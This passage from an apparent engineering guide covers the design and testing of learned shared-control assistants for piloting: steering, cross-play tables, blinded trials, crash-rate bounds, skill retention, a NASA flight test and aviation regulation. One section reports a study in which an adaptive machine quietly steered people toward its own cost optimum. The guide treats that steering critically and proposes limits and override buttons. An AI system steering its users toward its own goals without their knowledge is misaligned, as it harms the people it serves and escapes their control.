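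None of these studies compares announced updates with unannounced ones, but there are reasons to announce them. Merel and colleagues' simulated users gained most from a decoder that looked ahead when the users expected it to change, and a pilot who has been warned may test the controls gently instead of trusting old habits. A short demonstration may be better than a message. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, people start with a wrong idea of what the robot can do and revise it by watching, so it sometimes helps if the robot chooses an action that reveals its abilities. After an update, a drone assistant could perform one landing by itself at a safe height before sharing the controls again.

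### May an assistant steer the pilot?

Most shared-control systems take the pilot's goal as given and help reach it. Nikolaidis and colleagues object that people sometimes choose badly. Someone may pick a grasp that will drop the object, or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one, and an assistant that only follows will help them do it. Steering the person may also have medical uses. Samuel Burden, one of the professors leading the muscle-signal research, suggests in Gillam's article that in rehabilitation, an interface could draw out movements that are hard to command or explain.

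The reason for caution is the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, in which people did as well as they could and still ended up where the machine's cost function was lowest, with nothing on the screen to tell them so. The researchers conclude that algorithms may need limits when their goals conflict with those of their users. In principle, a person could reason about the machine's strategy and counter it, but the machine could then move to a higher level of reasoning too, and the researchers saw no sign that participants tried to counter it.

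Whether those participants were harmed depends on the comparison. Their predicted cost at the machine's optimum, 0.096, is a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium they would have reached with a slow machine, but 20% higher than with a machine that simply follows quickly. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the one-third reduction while having a design that is better for the user and not selling it. A fair baseline is the best assistant the designer could have built that doesn't steer the user.

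With such a baseline, the limit can go into the training problem. For the machine in the third experiment it would be

$$\min_L\; c_M \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_H \le 0.080 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the person has agreed to accept. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the slope stays at 1 and no steering occurs. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the slope can fall to about 0.9. The person's cost then rises by 6%, and the machine's falls by 29%, from 0.020 to 0.014. This might be a fair exchange if the machine's cost stands for something the person's employer cares about, such as battery wear.

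But a real pilot's cost function is unknown. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) presents a method that works without it in a simple case. In each round, the machine first holds its action still while the person finds their best response. It then moves in step with the person, who can shift its action toward a value they prefer, and it takes the point where they stop as its next estimate of their optimum. In the smallest version, the theory predicts that the machine's remaining error halves with each round after the first. Eighty people played that version and 20 played each of three larger ones, and the machine's estimates converged on the person's optimum in all four. The experimenters had again set the cost function themselves, and it was about as simple as possible, with no conflict between the two players.

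The machine that served the person and the one that steered people to its own optimum both worked by varying a rule and measuring the response. A pilot might not be able to tell from the feel of the stick which machine was assisting. Anyone approving an assistant that learns in use should therefore check which cost function its updates reduce, as well as how well pilots like it.

A pilot who consents to one kind of steering hasn't consented to all steering. Before the flight, a pilot can agree that the assistant may push hard to avoid a collision, since they would want that even while making a mistake. If the disagreement is only about which platform to visit first, the assistant should push much less, and the pilot should have a clear way to refuse. That refusal should not depend entirely on the assistant's estimate of the pilot. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulations, some users who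 would never switch goals still ended up at the robot's goal. They had begun by moving straight ahead, which was consistent with either goal, and the robot had nearly reached its own goal by the time it inferred that they were stubborn. A cap on the assistant's share of control, like the one in SARI, or a button that ends the steering immediately would have worked without the robot inferring anything about the user.

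An assistant's influence on people can also outlast their use of it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, people who learned a game from machine players made more machine-like moves than people in all-human groups. So did the fourth generation of players, three steps removed from those who had learned from the machines. An instructor who has flown for months with a steering assistant could likewise pass on its preferences to students, including those that make sense only with the assistant on. Occasional flights with the assistant off would help reveal this. If the pilot goes straight back to the old route, they were probably giving way to the assistant. If they keep to the new one, the designer can ask them why.

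## Testing the pair with real people

An assistant is ready when people who had no part in its training fly better with it than without it, and any remaining failures are rare enough to accept. Testing starts with simulated pilots, then moves to a controlled trial, a set of flights after the assistant is removed, and finally a flight test. Each stage costs more than the one before, so finding faults early saves money.

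### Reading a cross-play table

Before any person flies, the engineer runs a cross-play test with simulated pilots that were not used in training. In this invented example, three columns show new pilots of the types used in training, such as clones of new people. The fourth shows a type that no assistant trained with, a scripted pilot that lets an error build up before correcting it. Each cell gives the percentage of 1,000 flights that crashed.

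| Assistant trained with | New noisy experts | New clones | New equation pilots | Scripted pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| Noisy experts | 4 | 35 | 15 | 14 |
| Clones | 9 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Equation pilots | 16 | 52 | 3 | 11 |
| All three types | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The diagonal cells (4, 6 and 3) pair each assistant with the type of pilot it trained with. Because the partner is familiar, a high crash rate there would suggest a problem with the reward, the learning algorithm or the assistant's authority.

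The off-diagonal cells show how each assistant performs with unfamiliar pilots, and each should be compared with the no-assistant row in the same column. The assistant trained with noisy experts lowers the clones' crash rate from 60% to 35% but raises the equation pilots' rate from 8% to 15%, so it should not go on to human testing. The assistant trained with all three pilot types reduces crashes for every type, though slightly less than the specialist trained with that type.

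Small differences between cells may be due to chance. With 1,000 flights per cell, the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, and with 100 flights it is about 10. A second table should give arrival rates, because an assistant that only hovers will rarely crash. Cross-play is better at finding harm than at predicting how well people will do. For example, Schaff and Walter's cloned pilot almost never landed on target with an assistant that later helped people succeed about 90% of the time.

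### A trial with a dummy assistant

In the trial, each participant flies with the assistant and with a dummy that passes every command through unchanged. Neither the participants nor the person collecting their ratings should know which is which, because people who expect help may rate the flights more highly. The dummy should not copy the assistant's processing delay. If the assistant delays commands by 50 milliseconds, that is a drawback of using it, and the comparison would miss it if the dummy had the same delay.

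Half the participants start with the assistant and half with the dummy, an arrangement called counterbalancing. Suppose practice raises success by 10 percentage points between the first and second blocks of flights, and the assistant raises it by 15. People who get the assistant second do 25 points better with it than with the dummy, while people who get it first do 5 points better. Averaging the two groups gives 15, the assistant's true effect. If everyone had the assistant second, its measured benefit would be 25 points because it would include the gain from practice.

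Counterbalancing doesn't help if flying with the assistant changes how people fly afterwards. Someone who has learned to release the stick near the pad may crash when the dummy takes over, which makes the assistant look better than it is. The engineer can check for this by comparing the two groups on their first blocks alone. If the assistant's advantage is much smaller there, the trial needs either a longer break between blocks or separate groups for the assistant and the dummy.

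Participants should also practise before each block until their results level off. Otherwise the trial partly measures their surprise at the change. The engineer should leave the practice flights out of the main comparison but still report any crashes in them, because every future user will also have a first flight.

The study should report success, crashes, workload and sense of control separately. In a combined score, fewer crashes could offset more timeouts, making the assistant seem to have no effect. A rescue by a safety pilot should count as a crash. Workload can be measured by the size and frequency of participants' stick movements, together with Cooper-Harper ratings if they are trained test pilots or a questionnaire if they are not.

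Sense of control is usually a matter of asking people, but an engineer can also measure who is leading. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a method for a steering wheel that a driver and a motor both turn. For each of them, it multiplies the torque $\tau$ by the car's sideways speed $\dot y$ and averages the result over a short window $\Delta T$:

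$$w = \frac{1}{\Delta T}\int_{t-\Delta T}^{t} \tau(s)\,\dot y(s)\,ds.$$

A positive $w$ means the torque acts in the direction the car is moving. If both values are positive, the driver is leading with the motor's support. If the driver's is positive and the motor's is negative, the driver is overriding the motor. If only the motor's is positive, the motor is leading, and the driver may or may not agree with it. For a drone, the pilot's command and the assistant's correction could replace the two torques. A pilot who reports being in full control while the assistant leads for most of the flight may not realize how much the assistant is doing.

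The analysis should treat each person, not each flight, as one data point. A sign test gives $p = 0.02$ if 13 of 16 people do better with the assistant, and $p = 0.08$ if 12 do.

### What 320 flights without a crash can show

Suppose 16 people each make 20 assisted flights and nobody crashes. If the true crash rate is $p$ and the flights are independent, the probability of no crashes in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

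$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 320 flights the bound is about 0.9%. But flights by the same person tend to turn out alike. Suppose the correlation between them, $\rho$, is 0.3, and 10% of all flights crash. A person who has crashed once then has a 37% chance of crashing on any other given flight. When each person makes $m$ flights, the effective sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{320}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 48,$$

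which raises the bound to about 6%. The same perfect record is therefore consistent with a crash in every 16 or so flights. The next table uses the same correlation for other designs.

| People | Flights each | Total flights | Effective sample | Upper bound on crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 320 | 48 | 6.1% |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 52 | 5.6% |
| 64 | 5 | 320 | 145 | 2.0% |
| 320 | 1 | 320 | 320 | 0.9% |

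Having the same 16 people fly five times as many flights hardly helps, because their effective sample size can never exceed 16/0.3, or about 53. Recruiting more people helps much more.

A record with no crashes contains no information about the correlation, so the engineer has to estimate it from other data, such as the dummy flights. If people crash in 20% of their dummy flights on average and fly 20 each, their individual crash rates would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points if the flights were independent, and about 23 if the correlation were 0.3. The correlation may be different with the assistant on, so the engineer should calculate the bound for several values. In the worst case, where each person's flights all turn out the same way, the effective sample is 16 and the bound is 17%.

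The team should set the highest acceptable crash rate before the trial. If people crash in 4% of dummy flights, showing that the crash rate with the assistant is below 6% doesn't show that the assistant is safer. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a difference sooner, but they are evidence about safety only if separate data show that they predict crashes. The results also apply only to people and conditions like those in the trial, so testing sixteen rested students in still air reveals little about how a tired operator would do in gusts.

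### Taking the assistant away

Measuring how reliance on the assistant affects a pilot's own skill takes repeated sessions with it, followed by flights without it. It also takes a second group that flies just as often with the dummy, to show how much pilots improve through unassisted practice. Suppose both groups start with a 40% success rate when flying alone, and after the sessions the assisted group reaches 55% alone and the dummy group 70%. The assisted pilots have gained skill, but 15 points less than they would have gained by practising without help.

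Performance in the first few flights after removal is worth examining separately. A drop that disappears within three flights suggests that the pilot had formed habits suited to the assistant, such as a lighter touch on the stick. If the drop persists, the pilot's skill may have developed more slowly or declined. Testing again a week or more later shows which effects last. In a simulator, the engineer can also switch off the assistant mid-flight without warning, since a real failure may be just as sudden.

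Wada reports an experiment of this kind, with more detail in an earlier paper by Tada and colleagues. Eighteen young people who drove less than once a month reversed into a parking space in a simulator. A motor on the steering wheel applied a torque of

$$\tau = -C\,|e|\,(\theta - \theta_d),$$

where $e$ is the car's distance from the planned path, $\theta$ is the wheel angle and $\theta_d$ is the angle that would bring the car back. Because of the factor $|e|$, the help faded as the car approached the path. Six people had no help ($C = 0$), six had moderate help ($C = 0.5$) and six had strong help ($C = 1$). Each made 10 attempts before this phase, 10 during it and 6 afterwards without help.

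After the motor was switched off, both assisted groups followed the path more closely than they had at first, as long as they started where they had practised. When they chose their own starting point, only the group given strong help was still significantly better ($p = 0.048$). The group without help did not improve significantly ($p = 0.057$).

These results show that steering help need not prevent learning, but they are weak evidence that it teaches better than practice alone. The groups changed differently over the experiment ($p = 0.029$), but that test includes the assisted phase, when the motor was itself reducing the error. Wada also found that people whose error fell most during assistance improved most afterwards ($r = 0.73$). But both improvements are measured from the same initial error, so someone who started unusually badly would show a large improvement in both. This alone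 would produce a correlation of 0.5 if the three error scores were unrelated and equally variable. The parking layout also never changed, so people may simply have memorized the manoeuvre.

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, used an assistant to choose what people should practise. Fifty people with no racetrack experience drove a simulated racing circuit. Most of them drove two laps with the assistant supplying 80% of every control input. The software compared these laps with each person's unassisted ones to find which of steering, throttle and braking improved most with help. This approach draws on the idea from educational psychology that learners are readiest to learn what they can already do with assistance.

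Thirty of the participants were randomly assigned to practise for five minutes, alone or with targeted help. The targeted assistant left the chosen control entirely to the driver and supplied 80% of the other two. Everyone then drove three laps without help.

| Change from first to last unassisted laps | Practised alone | Practised with targeted help |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 s | −29 s |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
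| Jerk (lower means smoother driving) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Laps completed within three minutes | +7 points | +28 points |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in completed laps was not. Lap times cover only completed laps, so they leave out the worst drives. The study supports designing an assistant that leaves people something to practise. It doesn't show how ordinary assistance affects learning, because it compared two kinds of practice after similar assisted laps.

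People's impressions during practice were poor evidence of what they learned. They found the targeted assistant more challenging than the strong one but about equally helpful. One person, who had practised steering, "didn't feel like I was better when doing it" but noticed an improvement afterwards. Researchers who only ask people whether the assistant helped can therefore miss its effect on their skill.

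Neither study reports a test days or weeks later, so they don't show whether months of relying on assistance would erode a pilot's skill, though that is a reasonable worry. Until longer studies exist, an operator can schedule regular unassisted flights in a simulator and compare each pilot's results over time.

### A flight test to copy

A flight test adds real motion, weather and risk, but few pilots can take part. NASA's evaluation of the rocket controller that misclassified brisk stick movements as vibration is a good model for making the most of a small test. Hanson and colleagues used an F/A-18 in place of the rocket and had only two pilots and 25 runs of about 70 seconds each.

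The researchers chose six cases to match the controller's three purposes, which were to leave a healthy vehicle alone, to improve tracking after a failure and to contain an instability. The pilots flew each case with adaptation on and off in back-to-back runs, so that the weather and the aircraft's weight changed little between runs. The pilots rated each run as soon as it ended. The software estimated the loads on the imaginary rocket and disengaged the experimental controls if the loads passed a limit.

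| Case | Runs with adaptation off / on | Result with adaptation on |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy vehicle | 4 / 4 | In three of four pairs, more workload and tracking error, with equal or worse PIO ratings |
| Two steering failures, spaced apart | 2 / 2 | The autopilot tracked better, but the pilots tracked worse |
| Wind shear and two failures at once | 2 / 3 | One attempt had a growing oscillation; with gentler flying, Pilot A tracked about as well as without adaptation |
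| Gain too high, with sloshing fuel | 1 / 1 | Pilot B finished the run, having exceeded the load limit without adaptation |
| Gain too high, with unstable bending | 1 / 1 | The rocket still exceeded its bending limit, but much later |
| Gain too high, with the whole vehicle unstable | 2 / 2 | Both pilots used smaller stick movements; without adaptation, both lost the simulated rocket |

Each pilot flew the healthy vehicle at the start and end of the flight, which showed how much the pilots themselves had changed. With adaptation off, Pilot A gave the vehicle a PIO rating of 5 the first time and 3 the second, after learning not to chase every error.

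The last case shows why one measure of workload is not enough. Without adaptation, Pilot B got into a full oscillation and held the stick at its limits, reversing it only about once every eight seconds. With adaptation, Pilot B reversed the stick more often but gave a better PIO rating. The oscillating vehicle would have seemed easier to fly if workload had been measured only by the number of reversals.

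The test had some weaknesses. The pilots selected each case on a cockpit display, so they presumably knew whether adaptation was on. Judging by the test card numbers, they also probably flew with adaptation off first in five of the six cases. If so, practice would have favoured adaptation and can't explain why the pilots tracked worse with it after the spaced failures. A test of a new assistant should still vary the order and hide the setting where that is safe.

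A test with two pilots can expose a fault but can't rule one out. If one pilot in ten flies in a way that triggers an oscillation, a test with two pilots has an 81% chance of including no such pilot. It would take 29 pilots to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With only a few pilots, the team should choose people with different techniques, ask them to fly abruptly as well as smoothly, and repeat the tasks that caused trouble in the simulator.

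### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems support a person's decisions, Level 2 systems act automatically under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A shared-control assistant fits Level 2 best.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed. In collaboration, the pilot and the system can both propose changes to the plan and to who does what. An assistant that adds corrections within fixed limits is closer to cooperation.

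The concept paper lists several objectives that matter for shared control. The system should check that its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured, and should indicate the level of confidence in its output. The developer should provide recordings detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did and how it interacted with the pilot. Pilots should learn what to do when the system detects that it is outside its limits.

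The pilot's command is one of those inputs, so the stated limits should include how hard and how quickly the pilot may move the stick. EASA's 2026 paper also advises regulators to ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It would be hard to justify a role that requires the pilot to fly gently in an emergency.

Other objectives are harder to apply. The concept paper calls for a system to request a cross-check when procedures require one and to explain its decisions, but an assistant that adjusts commands 50 times a second can't do this for every correction. The paper accepts training before the flight as a form of explanation and says real-time explanations have no benefit when time is critical. For shared control, a demonstration beforehand and a detailed recording afterwards are more practical.

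These European documents are guidance and proposals, not final rules. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not finished responding to them by 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

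The guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until the next version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for comments until 12 August. In early December, EASA's consultation page still listed that version as a proposed issue. Developers who train an assistant with reinforcement learning therefore have no settled European standard to design to, and should discuss the evidence with the regulator early.

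The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. It sets out principles and planned work but does not specify how to test a pilot and a learned assistant together.

### Deciding whether the assistant is ready

The team should agree on the limits for each test below before seeing any results.

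| Question | Test | Failing result | Design step to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant help the kinds of pilot it trained with? | Diagonal of the cross-play table | No better than the no-assistant row | Reward, learning algorithm or authority |
| Does it harm unfamiliar pilots? | Off-diagonal cells | Any cell clearly worse than the same pilot alone | Range of training partners |
| Does it make oscillation more likely? | Sine-wave inputs, then abrupt tasks with people | Large added lag, or a PIO rating of 4 or worse | Filters, update rate and the delays of the simulated pilots |
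| Do new people fly better with it? | Blind, counterbalanced trial with a dummy | Most people do no better than with the dummy | Simulated pilot, starting with human mistakes it never makes |
| Are crashes rare enough? | Upper bound, adjusted for repeated flights by each person | Bound above the agreed limit | Authority and training situations if there were crashes; number of people tested if there were none |
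| Do people keep control? | Ratings and the measure of who is leading | People often fight the assistant or feel overridden | Penalty on large corrections, or the cap on authority |
| Can people still fly without it? | Removal test with a dummy group, repeated later | Assisted group does worse alone than the dummy group | How much of the task the assistant leaves to the pilot |
| Do the results hold in the air? | Back-to-back flights with the assistant on and off | Worse ratings or more workload with it on | Simulator's vehicle model and the aggressiveness of the simulated pilots |
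| Do updates preserve the results? | Blind comparison of the fixed and updated versions | Updated version worse on any agreed measure | Size, timing and data of the updates |
| Can investigators explain a failure? | Reconstruction of a recorded flight | Pilot's raw command or the assistant's correction missing | Recording system |
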